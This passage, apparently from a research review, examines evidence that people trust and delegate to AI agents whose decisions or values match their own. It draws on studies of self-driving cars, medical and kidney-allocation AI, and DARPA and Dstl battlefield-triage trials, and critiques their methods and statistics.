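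*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003) presents a later version of the theory, in which people judge similarity by their "currently active values". On this view, an agent matched to the medic's general profile could still seem unlike her if it promoted values she wasn't thinking about when she reached A and B.

Researchers usually measure value similarity by asking people to rate whether the other party shares their values, as Mehrotra and colleagues did in the hostage-rescue experiment, where the ratings correlated with trust. They can also compare two measured value profiles, or design an agent to have similar values and see how people respond.

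*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* explains that the theory distinguishes social trust, which comes from similar intentions and values, from confidence, which comes from experience and past performance. The medic could be confident that an agent reads vital signs accurately, yet not trust it to choose between A and B because its priorities differ from hers. In the model, trust also influences confidence, so she might overestimate the skill of an agent that shares her values.

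It is less clear when people rely on trust. In another study from 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities was related to their judgements only when they felt they knew little about a hazard. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and its results contradicted that finding. There is therefore less reason to expect an experienced medic to depend less on trust than a civilian would. In an analysis not planned in advance, trust seemed to matter more to people who felt they had too little control over a hazard. The original finding concerned trust in the authorities' competence, so the failure to replicate it provides little evidence about shared values.

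### Whether similarity or trust comes first

A survey respondent who already dislikes nuclear power may distrust its regulators for that reason, then report that they have the wrong values. The survey would show the same correlation between values and trust as if the regulators' values had caused the distrust. *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2006) considers both prior attitudes and value similarity as explanations for trust in risk regulation. Similarly, a medic who has come to like an AI agent might say that it thinks as she does, without knowing anything about its priorities.

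More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem. *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, for example, uses survey data to test models in which value similarity leads to trust in local government, emergency volunteers or neighbours. The models fitted the data very well, but a model in which trust leads people to see similar values might have fitted just as well. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, accepts that most studies in the field are surveys that reveal little about causes, and calls for more experiments.

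In an experiment, researchers decide who meets a similar agent, so people's prior trust cannot explain the difference between groups. Several researchers have run such experiments with machines.

### Moral choices by cars and medical systems

In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018) asked 165 people, and then another 139, to imagine receiving medical care. Participants trusted both an AI system and human carers more when they shared the participants' views on treatment, but trusted the AI less overall.

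Yokoi and Nakayachi then studied self-driving cars in *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (2020). Participants read about an unavoidable accident and chose whom the car should save. They then read that a car in a similar situation had made either the same choice or the opposite one, and answered questions about how much they trusted it. *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) used the same procedure with another car scenario and with an AI system that decides which hospital patients to treat first.

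| Participants | Choice | What most people preferred | Did a match raise trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit one | Saving the five (about 80%) | Yes |
| 71 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and her baby | Not swerving (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| 196 students | The same | Not swerving (about 60%) | No clear effect |
| 270 students | Hit two people, or swerve and hit one | Saving the two (about 70%) | Yes |
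| 605 graduates | Treat one patient already in hospital first, or two who arrive later | Treating the one already there (about 80%) | Yes |

When Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *Trust in autonomous cars*, tested the woman-and-baby scenario with 609 graduates, trust rose when the car shared participants' wish to save more lives and also when it shared their objection to deliberate harm. Two earlier experiments had suggested that only the shared wish to save more lives mattered, but their small samples are a more likely explanation for that result. Participants read about either a car or a human driver, so if the researchers divided them evenly, each of the four groups had about 18 people in one experiment and 49 in the other.

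These experiments provide good evidence that agreement can cause trust, at least as measured by a questionnaire, but the agreement was about a decision rather than values. Someone who thinks it is wrong to swerve into one person may trust a car less after reading that it did so, without drawing any conclusion about its values. People can also make the same decision because of different values. A person who won't let the car hit a mother and baby may object to deliberate harm, or may just care more about babies.

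Yokoi concludes in his doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* ("An examination of what determines trust in self-driving cars"), that this effect would be hard to use in practice. Most people preferred to save the greater number in one scenario and refused to in another, so designers cannot learn what a user wants from a single case. This supports eliciting priorities in the situation itself, although the scenarios differed in who the victims were as well as in how many there were. Yokoi also notes that the research did not compare moral agreement with safety or accurate driving, so sharing a passenger's ethics may add little trust if the car brakes late.

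### A robot that learns how much risk to take

People who use an agent repeatedly can judge it by its results as well as its stated choices. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 buildings, a drone estimated the danger, and an agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The robot prevented injury but took about 15 seconds to deploy. The students made the final decision, then rated their trust in the agent's advice.

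The agent represents a person's priorities by two weights that add up to 1, one for health and one for time. In a simplified version of the task, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health and deploying the robot costs 10 units of time. If p is the chance that a gunman is inside, the expected costs are:

- 10 × (health weight) × p for going straight in
- 10 × (time weight) for using the robot

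Someone who weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3 should use the robot when 7p > 3, that is, when the danger exceeds about 43%. Someone who weights them equally should use it only when 5p > 5, which can never happen. An agent that appears neutral between health and time would therefore always recommend going in unprotected.

The agent can learn a person's weights from her decisions using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a range of possible weights and, after each building, assigns more probability to those that would have made her decision likely. The method also allows for the chance that she followed the advice because she trusted it, whatever her own preference.

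Each participant did three missions, each with a different agent. One agent assumed that the participant shared its weights. Another learnt the participant's weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own. The third, the adaptive agent, learnt her weights and adopted them. Participants did not know which agent they had.

In the first of two experiments, with 30 students, the adaptive agent started with weights estimated from earlier participants in the same task. In the second, with 24 students, it started with no information about what people prefer. The table compares the adaptive agent with one that did not learn.

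| Average result | Experiment 1, no learning | Experiment 1, adaptive | Experiment 2, no learning | Experiment 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Times the participant followed the advice (out of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Team performance, by the participant's own priorities | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

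Adapting raised trust considerably in the second experiment but not in the first. The agent that learnt a participant's weights without adopting them earned little more trust than the one that didn't learn, averaging 0.45 in the second experiment. No difference in performance within an experiment was statistically significant, although participants in the second experiment thought they had done better with the adaptive agent.

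Trust in the agent that didn't learn was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, probably because its weights suited students much better in the first. A good estimate of what similar people wanted in this task seems to have worked at least as well as learning each person's priorities from scratch. In the first experiment, participants were even less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because the adaptive agent's changing advice made it harder to predict.

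This weakens the case for a personal profile of the medic but supports asking about the situation. The successful estimate came from other people's choices in the same task, not from a general questionnaire. It worked for students at one university, most of whom cared more about health than time. It would work less well for medics who disagree about whether to treat A or B, because any shared estimate would be wrong for many of them.

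*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the second experiment again, along with a simulation of how danger affects the result. In the simulation, trust is on average α ÷ (α + β). Good advice increases α and bad advice increases β, by amounts that can differ from person to person. As an invented example, if α is 6 and β is 4, average trust is 0.6. Adding 2 to α after good advice raises it to 0.67, while adding 5 to β after bad advice lowers it to 0.4.

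With gunmen in 30% of buildings, misaligned weights usually did little harm to trust. This makes sense because advice to go in unprotected usually turns out well in a safer town, even for someone who would have preferred to be careful. When gunmen were in 70% of buildings, trust could fall very low, especially when a cautious person had a risk-taking agent. However, trust was generally low even between a person and an agent who were both extremely cautious. The simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so the agent seemed to waste time whenever a building was empty.

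The simulation cannot show that shared values cause trust, because it assumes that people trust advice that turns out well by their own priorities. It shows when different priorities would lead to noticeably different results. The human experiment had gunmen in 23 of the 40 buildings and did not compare safe towns with dangerous ones, so nobody has tested the effect of danger on real participants.

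It is also unclear whether these participants trusted the adaptive agent's values or had confidence in its skill. They knew nothing about its weights, and the researchers did not ask them whether the agent seemed to share their values. They saw an agent that usually recommended what they already wanted to do, and a competent adviser would have looked the same to them.

### When a similar adviser disagrees

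Trust matters most when an agent recommends something its user would not have done. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, tested this with choices about which patient should receive a kidney. They randomly assigned people to receive either no AI recommendations or recommendations from an AI whose ethical preferences were similar to or different from their own.

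People were more likely to change their decision when the AI that disagreed with them had similar preferences. Yet the dissimilar AI had a greater effect on decisions overall. Both results can hold because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. For example, if a similar AI disagrees in 10 cases out of 100 and persuades the person in 40% of them, it changes 4 decisions. A dissimilar AI that disagrees in 50 cases and persuades the person in only 20% of them changes 10. A medic could therefore resist a badly matched agent most of the time and still change more decisions to follow its advice than she would with a well-matched agent.

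The similar AI may have had greater success in disagreements because the choices were close, rather than because the medic trusted it more. An AI with nearly the same preferences as the medic will mostly disagree with her about close cases, and people often change their minds about those anyway, as Boerstler and colleagues found with kidney choices. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare disagreements over choices that the person found equally close.

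Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect came from the values expressed in the recommendations and did not depend on whether people perceived the AI as similar to themselves. This fits poorly with the theory of Siegrist and colleagues that people trust those who seem to share their values. It is consistent with the idea that people were responding to recommendations they found reasonable.

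### The same values in a machine and a person

Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, compared AI advisers with human ones. In their first experiment, 145 people aged 18 to 27 read statements on social issues from a conservative adviser and an open-minded one, and said which was more like them. Both advisers were AI systems for 73 participants and people for the rest. Participants then said whose advice they would seek and adopt in dilemmas about finance, healthcare and hiring. They clearly preferred the adviser they considered similar, and about as strongly for AI as for people.

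That experiment relied on perceived similarity, but Li and Xu controlled similarity in the second, which had 116 participants. Participants completed Schwartz's questionnaire and saw charts comparing their ten values with those of two advisers, one similar and one not. They then made decisions, some of which were factual judgements and others value judgements.

People again preferred the similar adviser, whether it was an AI or a person. In value judgements, however, the preference was weaker for AI. This difference was clear for adopting advice (p = .006 for the interaction) and borderline for seeking it (p = .053). In factual judgements, the preference did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. Li and Xu suggest that a question about values reminds people that a machine has no values of its own, which makes a match seem less meaningful.

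If that is right, matching would help a triage agent least in the choices it was meant for. But all the scenarios were imaginary, and none of the participants worked in the fields concerned. The charts also showed participants exactly how similar each adviser was to them, which made it easy to guess what the researchers were interested in. A medic, by contrast, has to infer an agent's values from what it does.

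The preference for a similar adviser was about as strong in factual judgements as in value judgements. An adviser's ranking of benevolence and power has no obvious bearing on a factual question, so people may have credited the similar adviser with knowledge it didn't have. In triage, a medic might accept an agent's estimate of A's chances because the agent shares her priorities, though that doesn't make the estimate reliable.

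Other studies suggest that people trust an AI less than a human even when it matches their values or preferences. Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues asked 415 people to imagine that a doctor or an AI system had prescribed their medicine. Participants trusted the AI less than the doctor, even when it had learnt which treatment they wanted and suggested it. In the experiment with 609 graduates, Yokoi and Nakayachi found that people thought a self-driving car could not feel sympathy for potential victims, and that this belief was associated with lower trust. The researchers did not vary how sympathetic the car seemed, so the evidence for this explanation is still correlational.

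The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI's advice aimed at the best overall outcome. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future. A medic who approved of an agent's choice between A and B might therefore still want to check its next choice.

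### Agreement on decisions and agreement on reasons

Most of the experiments manipulated what a machine decided or recommended, and left people to draw their own conclusions about its values.

| Study | How similarity entered the study |
|---|---|
| Siegrist and colleagues, the flood survey, Mehrotra and colleagues | Correlated people's ratings of similarity with trust |
| Li and Xu, first experiment | Asked people which adviser seemed more similar |
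| Yokoi and Nakayachi | Manipulated whether the machine made the participant's choice |
| Bhat and Shi | Manipulated whether the agent adopted the participant's trade-off |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Manipulated whether the AI had similar preferences |
| Li and Xu, second experiment | Manipulated the value profiles that participants saw |

An agent can match a person's decision for the wrong reasons. Suppose the medic treats B to save the most lives, while the agent would treat B because he belongs to its owner's unit. They agree this time but may not next time. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on the decision from agreement on the reasons. Their 121 participants, recruited online in the US and UK, completed the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each involving two conflicting values.

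One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who ranks benevolence above achievement, the researchers counted going to the party as the decision her values favour. Three AI advisers then replied:

- The fully matched adviser recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend.
- The decision-matched adviser recommended the party because it would strengthen her reputation.
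- The reason-matched adviser recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

Each adviser kept the same relation to the participant's values in all eight dilemmas. The researchers also controlled the wording better than in the hostage-rescue experiment. They had people who didn't know the intended labels read the replies, and required them to identify the right recommendation and the right value at least 85% of the time.

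When participants chose whom they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the reason-matched adviser 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31% and the decision-matched one 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people asking for advice may welcome a different conclusion if it starts from something they care about.

This is plausible, but the 40% should be compared with the roughly 33% that each of the three advisers would get if participants chose at random. The other two advisers both recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. The reason-matched adviser was the only one to recommend the other option, so participants may have liked it for offering a second opinion, whatever its reasons. The researchers had written a fourth type of reply, with the opposite decision and the opposite value, but did not show it to participants.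 Showing it would have helped to settle whether the reasons mattered. Between the two advisers that recommended the same decision, matching reasons made no detectable difference.

The "opposite" decision may have been the one the participant wanted. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the general questionnaire, and accept that it may differ from what the person would do. A woman who ranks benevolence first might want to stay home the night before an important presentation. The reason-matched adviser would then have agreed with both her values and her decision. The preference for this adviser was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, and participants generally leaned towards concern for others. If many of them wanted the career-minded option in these dilemmas but preferred a caring reason for it, this would produce the same result. Asking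 participants what they would do before showing them the replies would test this explanation.

Next, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They could consult an adviser, have it draft a message for them to review, or let it act for them. They could also now choose none of the advisers. The gap between the reason-matched and fully matched advisers shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matched one. This removed the earlier preference for the reason-matched adviser and left no statistically significant differences between advisers in the new tasks.

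The change makes sense if people want to hear another view when they make the final decision, but want an agent that acts alone to decide as they would. However, the tasks also differed, and participants had to guess how each adviser would handle them, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from handing over control.

The results on refusing help are clearer. Participants chose no adviser in 12% of cases where the adviser would be consulted, 27% where it would write a draft and 38% where it would act. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, including apologising to someone, donating to charity and screening job applicants, while drafting involved different ones. The same person was much more likely to refuse an adviser that would act than one that would only advise, even though a fully matched one was always available. Participants refused to let an adviser act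 about as often for personal tasks (37%) as for tasks that affected other people (40%).

People with stronger preferences between the conflicting values were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. For drafts, the refusal rate was 16% among those with the weakest preferences and 41% among those with the strongest. This analysis was exploratory, but the same pattern in triage would be inconvenient for designers. The medics with the clearest priorities should be the easiest to match an agent to, but they might also be the least willing to use it.

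Participants in Park and colleagues' study could always write the apology or screen the applicants themselves. A medic with forty casualties cannot treat them all, so she could be more willing to delegate, but the risk of a death could make her less willing. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) studies triage and measures priorities for that setting instead of using a general questionnaire.

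## Trials of matched AI agents in medical triage

DARPA's In the Moment programme has run several trials to test the conclusion stated in the title of *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. DARPA's page on the programme, *In the Moment*, contrasts it with research on chatbots, where the main aim is to avoid offensive behaviour. For these trials, researchers needed agents whose priorities they could set, so that one would favour saving the most lives and another the worst off.

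### Setting a language model to a medic's priorities

The simplest way to set a language model's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each attribute, one for a high level and one for a low level, and ran each prompt five times per scenario. For an agent meant to score high on an attribute, each answer under the high prompt counted in favour of the option chosen, and each answer under the low prompt counted against it.

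Suppose the model tends to treat casualty A whatever its instructions are. When prompted to prioritise saving the most lives, it chooses A three times and B twice. When prompted to do the opposite, it chooses A all five times. A simple vote under the first prompt would pick A. With the weights, A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the agent treats B. The method favours the option that the instruction made more likely, which helps to cancel out the model's bias.

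*ALIGN* later tested newer models on the same scenarios with a single prompt. It also tested Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value. The table shows how often each agent chose the option that matched its target, averaged over the six attributes and over high and low targets.

| Model | Tested by | Without a target | With a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Hu and colleagues | 50% | 48% |
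| Mistral 7B | Hu and colleagues | 50% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | Hu and colleagues | 50% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *ALIGN* | 50% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *ALIGN* | 49% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | *ALIGN* | 50% | 75% |
| Kaleido-XXL | *ALIGN* | – | 83% |

A model given no target scores about 50%, because a model that always treats B, for example, is right when the target is high and wrong when it is low. A score above 50% therefore shows only that an agent responds to its target. Falcon 7B did not score above 50%, but all these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

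Performance on some attributes was also weaker than the averages suggest. Kaleido-XXL was right only half the time on fairness. It was right every time on following protocol, but the dataset has just three scenarios for that attribute, so the perfect score covers six decisions.

### Scoring the options instead of choosing

A medic's priorities are rarely just high or low. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the language model does not make the decision. It reads five similar examples with known scores, then rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, from 0 to 1. A formula then picks the option closest to the person's target:

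d = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … ]

where s is the option's score on an attribute and t is the person's target for it. Suppose the medic's targets are 0.9 for affiliation and 0.6 for merit. Treating a comrade who caused the crash scores 1 and 0.1, so its distance from her targets is about 0.51. Treating a blameless stranger scores 0 and 0.9, for a distance of about 0.95, so the agent treats the comrade.

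For a team of medics, the model has to score the options only once, and the formula can then apply any medic's targets to those scores. Someone reviewing a bad decision can also see whether the model misjudged the options or the targets were wrong. The method did better than the alternatives on general moral questions and on ratings of chatbot replies.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to battlefield scenarios. In one, a medic can treat a soldier from her unit with internal injuries or an enemy with a bad leg wound, and the rules of engagement require neutral treatment. A baseline agent, the language model without a target, followed the rules and treated the enemy. An agent with a target of 90 out of 100 for favouring its own side treated the soldier. Across all targets,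 the matched agents' average alignment score was 31% higher than the baseline's.

However, choosing the nearest option can exaggerate moderate priorities. Suppose the medic's target for affiliation is 60 and the two options score 100 and 0. The first is always nearer, so the agent would treat the comrade every time, even though the medic has only a moderate preference for doing so. The agent's average affiliation score would be 100, 40 points above the target. Scenarios with less extreme options would reduce the problem, but the choice between A and B has only two options.

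### Retrieving past cases

The programme also built agents that reason from earlier cases. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds past decisions similar to the current one and adapts them. It simulates the possible outcomes of each action, lists factors for and against, and weights them by how much they seem to matter to the person it represents. Alongside language models, Cohn and colleagues' trials used a system of this kind, which retrieved cases by both the medical details and the decision-maker's profile.

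For A and B, such an agent might find an earlier case in which a medic with similar priorities left a badly bleeding man to treat someone with better odds of survival. It could show our medic that case, which may be easier to judge than a list of scores. But she has probably faced few such choices herself, so most of the cases would have to come from other people. Rauch and colleagues' short paper describes the design but doesn't test it.

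McVay and colleagues report that the programme's later matched agents came significantly closer to their targets than the baseline did on merit, affiliation, personal safety and "search or stay". They also did so on several invented pairs of attributes and on combinations of all four taken from real participants. These four-attribute combinations are the most relevant, because an agent for our medic would have to match her whole profile. The advantage held with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The slides do not give its size, only that it was greater than the variation in people's own scores.

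### The dry run and the study that followed

Cohn and colleagues' first trial of trust, which they call a dry run, had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They answered probes about two attributes, quality of life and saving the most lives. The researchers produced agents for 14 to 16 targets. Participants saw an anonymous decision-maker's choices, then rated how much they trusted it and how willing they would be to delegate to it. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

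A null result from 32 people is weak evidence that matching makes no difference. If the true correlation were .22, as in a later military sample, and each person rated three agents, the trial would have had only about a 58% chance of finding a significant link, assuming the ratings were independent. The small number of probes would also have made a real link harder to find.

The next study tested the same two attributes with clearer scenarios. This time, participants put more trust in agents that shared their priorities on saving the most lives, and were more willing to delegate to them. The results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent.

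The clearer scenarios may explain the improvement, but the researchers also showed participants the options that each agent had rejected, which could matter a lot. A medic who sees only that an agent treated B may not realise that it left A to die unless she also sees that it could have treated A.

### What rescoring can show

Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same data, using answers from a larger calibration group to interpret each person's choices. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They say they changed nothing else in the analysis, so the new scoring must explain the different result.

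Better scoring can reveal a real link that noise had hidden. If the trust ratings are accurate but the alignment scores are noisy, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in alignment scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation is .30. With a reliability of .25, researchers would observe a correlation of .15, which a small study could easily miss. With a reliability of .64, they would observe .24. Quality of life could have followed this pattern, since it is harder to judge from a short description than the odds of survival.

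Researchers could also get the same result by trying different scoring methods until one reaches significance. If they try five unrelated methods when no link exists, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). That figure probably overstates the risk here, because Cohn and colleagues describe only one new method and different ways of scoring the same answers usually agree to some extent.

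The researchers developed the method after seeing disappointing results, so the quality-of-life finding still needs testing on new participants. The later military results do not test it because they cover four other attributes.

### The military sample

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. They report results for up to 64 participants. After each participant answered the probes, the researchers selected the targets that matched their profile most and least closely. Participants then saw decisions by a matched agent, a mismatched agent and a baseline agent, and rated their trust in each.

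Alignment correlated with trust at .22 when the agents were configured on one attribute (63 people, 189 ratings) and at .23 when they were configured on several (64 people, 256 ratings). Both correlations were statistically significant, but each accounts for only about 5% of the variance in trust. The researchers deliberately included an agent as unlike the participant as possible, so trust would probably differ less between two agents that both roughly suit a medic.

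The results for delegation look much stronger. When participants had to choose between the matched agent and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

The two findings are compatible because a correlation compares ratings across all medics, whereas a forced choice compares two agents as judged by the same medic. Suppose some medics rate more generously than others, so that their average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.65 on a five-point scale, and every medic rates the matched agent 0.3 points above the baseline. All of them would choose the matched agent, but the correlation between matching and trust would be only about .22, because most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between medics. If each rating also varied at random with a standard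 deviation of 0.2, about 86% would choose the matched agent and the correlation would barely change.

Medics can therefore choose one agent much more often than the other even if they trust it only slightly more. Their choices show which agent they prefer, but not how strongly or whether they trust either one. If our medic would rather make the decision herself, a forced choice between two agents gives her no way to say so. When Park and colleagues let people refuse help with everyday tasks, people refused in 38% of the cases where an adviser would act for them.

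The 85% figure is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all 256 choices were independent. If each of the 64 people made the same choice every time, there were only 64 independent choices and the margin is about 9 points, but 85% is still far above 50%.

McVay and colleagues also report that each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the matched agent by 2.75. If the probability started at 50%, a one-unit rise would increase it to 73%, and a second would increase it to 88%. But the slides do not define the unit. If one unit covers the whole range of alignment scores, a two-unit rise is impossible.

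A baseline agent has no target, and in Adams and colleagues' triage work it also chooses directly instead of scoring the options. If the trial used agents like these, medics may have preferred the matched agent partly because of how it makes decisions. A fairer test would compare the matched agent with one built in the same way for a different medic. The mismatched agent could serve this purpose, but the slides give forced-choice results only for the matched agent against the baseline.

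### Agreement and explanations among civilians

People without medical training also trust an agent more when it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians recruited through Reddit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk made four triage decisions. They then saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in similar scenarios. For example, a scenario about treating a child who would have a better quality of life afterwards was matched with one about a different child with a different injury.

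The researchers randomly assigned participants to see explanations of the agent's decisions, to have explanations they could open with a button, or to receive none. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). The correlation between agreement and trust was .15 in the larger Reddit sample and .22 in the smaller one, close to the figures for military medics.

Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their claim that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the agent. The table combines the regression's coefficients to show the odds of a higher trust rating, relative to a participant who disagreed with the agent and had to press a button to see explanations.

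| Explanation | Agent made the opposite choice | Agent made the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Displayed | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Showing an explanation, compared with showing none, made a larger difference to people who disagreed with the agent (0.94 against 0.64) than to people who agreed (1.86 against 1.68). The researchers describe the opposite pattern. Neither pattern is reliable, because the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .89 and p = .36 for the two comparisons). The researchers also found no clear support for their prediction that the effects of agreement and explanations would add to each other.

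The overall effect of explanations is also uncertain. People who received none tended to trust the agent less than those with an explanation button, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Explanations from a triage agent could still help most when the medic would have chosen differently, which is when they are most needed.

The study's measure of trust could also inflate the effect of agreement. Participants rated statements about whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and whether it matched their own approach to decisions. Someone who has just seen an agent make the same choice she did will naturally agree that it shares her approach, even if she doesn't trust it any more.

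### The British trials

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trials covered merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives saved, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", which was actually an AI matched or mismatched to their priorities, and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.

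These trials could provide the new evidence needed to test the rescored American data, since they included quality of life and used different participants. For the test to be fair, the researchers would have to choose a scoring method before looking at the trust ratings. Dstl's March 2026 account gave no results, and Langford reported in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that analysis was still under way.

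The trials may also show whether a profile carries over from a desktop to a more realistic setting. If a medic favours the worst off on a screen but saves the most lives in virtual reality, researchers would have to decide which set of choices the agent should match. Her trust ratings could help by showing which agent she prefers after experiencing both settings.

### From "decides as I would" to "shares my values"

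People in these trials may have been responding to the agents' decisions alone, as in the experiments with self-driving cars, although supporters of matching often describe the results as evidence that people trust agents with similar values. Cohn and colleagues showed participants only what each agent decided, with no explanation and no information about its profile, and McVay and colleagues calculated alignment from the decisions that participants saw.

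Participants may also have trusted agents whose choices almost anyone would find sensible. Suppose 80% of participants would treat a child first, but all of them rate their trust at 4 for an agent that does so and 3 for one that doesn't. Agents that agree with the participant would then average 3.8 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3), and agents that disagree would average 3.2. Trust would appear to depend on agreement even though agreement had no effect on anyone's ratings.

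Cohn and colleagues argue that differences in trust must come from alignment, because all participants saw the same scenarios. That rules out differences between scenarios, but some agents may also have been more appealing than others. The later military trial could have the same problem. If most medics dislike the idea of staying in cover while a casualty calls for help, an agent that puts its own safety first will be both unpopular and a poor match for most of them.

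Researchers could check this by comparing how different medics rate the same agent. If matching matters, medics who put their own safety first should trust the cautious agent more than other medics do. If general appeal explains the result, both groups should rate it about the same. The trial data needed for this comparison probably already exist.

Researchers would need another analysis to separate the effect of shared values from that of shared decisions. For each agent, they could count how many of the decisions a medic saw matched her own, then test whether the similarity between her profile and the agent's still predicts trust after controlling for that number. If it doesn't, counting agreements would predict trust just as well.

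Researchers could also show a medic two agents that both treat patient B in every case she sees. One explains that B has the better odds of survival, and the other explains that B belongs to its unit. If she puts survival first and trusts the first agent more, its reasons have affected her trust. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison using everyday dilemmas and found no detectable difference between two advisers that gave the same advice for different reasons. That suggests decisions may matter more than values, but nobody has tested this with medics in triage.

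Before delegating, the medic could review cases in which the most likely rules lead to different decisions, including some in which a stranger has the better odds. A few of these cases would give her a better basis for trust than a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Trust in an agent not known to be an AI

Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human or artificial, and the British participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise. Opinions about AI therefore could not affect the ratings, which makes it easier to see the effect of the decisions themselves.

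It also means that the ratings may not measure trust in an AI. A British medic who believed she was judging another medic could assume, for example, that the other medic had years of training and could be held responsible if a casualty died. *Who is more trustworthy?* compares human and AI triage doctors and finds that people trust the human more, partly because the AI feels more distant. Making the AI seem more human reduced the gap.

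Other evidence on the effect of disclosure is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and research by Candrian and Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI. In Candrian and Scherer's research, the AI seemed less likely to act in its own interests because it appeared to lack feelings and intentions.

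Disclosure could lower trust in every agent equally, in which case matching would help as much as before. It could also weaken the effect of matching. Li and Xu's experiment suggests this, because people's preference for a similar adviser on value judgements was weaker when the adviser was an AI.

The forced choices might not reveal either change. If disclosure lowered the medic's trust in the matched agent and the baseline equally, she would still prefer the matched one, but she might no longer be willing to delegate to it. To measure this, researchers could tell a random half of the medics that the decision-makers are AI systems and give all the medics the option to keep the decision.

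## Whether an agent should act on the priorities it elicits

Medics in the American trials preferred agents matched to their own priorities, but that does not settle whether anyone should build them. If our medic's profile showed that she would treat a comrade's broken arm before helping a stranger who is bleeding to death, an agent that copied her faithfully would let the stranger die.

The argument for acting on elicited priorities is that experts reasonably disagree about cases such as A and B, where no option is uniquely right, that people delegate more readily to an agent that decides as they would, and that delegating can save time and lives.

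### How far the four claims go

Disagreement alone proves little, since experts also disagree when some are tired, prejudiced or wrong. Researchers could rule out some of these causes by letting medics rest, giving them exact odds and having them discuss their reasons. If they still disagreed, the dispute would probably be about values. The choice between A and B looks like such a case. Medics who disagree over whether to favour their own unit might agree after the discussion.

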